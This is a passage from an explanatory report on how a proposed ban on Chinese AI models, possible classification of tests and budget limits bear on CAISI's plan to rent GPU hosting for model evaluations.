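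The committees' proposed ban could hinder CAISI's testing. Bot Mutiny reports that the ban would keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, except through a narrow waiver process. A company hosting GLM-5.2 for CAISI would be running a Chinese model under a federal contract, so the two recommendations would conflict unless the waivers covered evaluation.

Classifying the work would change what kind of host the government needs. In March, NIST asked for a host that could protect controlled unclassified information, but that ability does not qualify a company to handle classified tests. If the NSA took over the most sensitive hacking evaluations, it would have to run them on systems approved for classified work. CAISI could still use a commercial host for public benchmarks and other unclassified tests. CAISI needs the same number of GPUs whether or not it publishes the results.

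Money is a constraint, and paying enough engineers to test many models quickly would cost more than renting GPUs. At the $2 per GPU-hour used earlier, keeping 16 H200s all year would cost about $280,000, or 2.8% of the center's $10 million budget, so GPU rental alone is probably not what makes money a constraint.

These decisions also came too late to have caused the first delay in the purchase. NIST had expected to issue its request for quotations by the end of March, two months before Trump signed the order. The reports about the order, the exemption and the center's supervision do not mention the hosting purchase, so they are not evidence that NIST dropped it.
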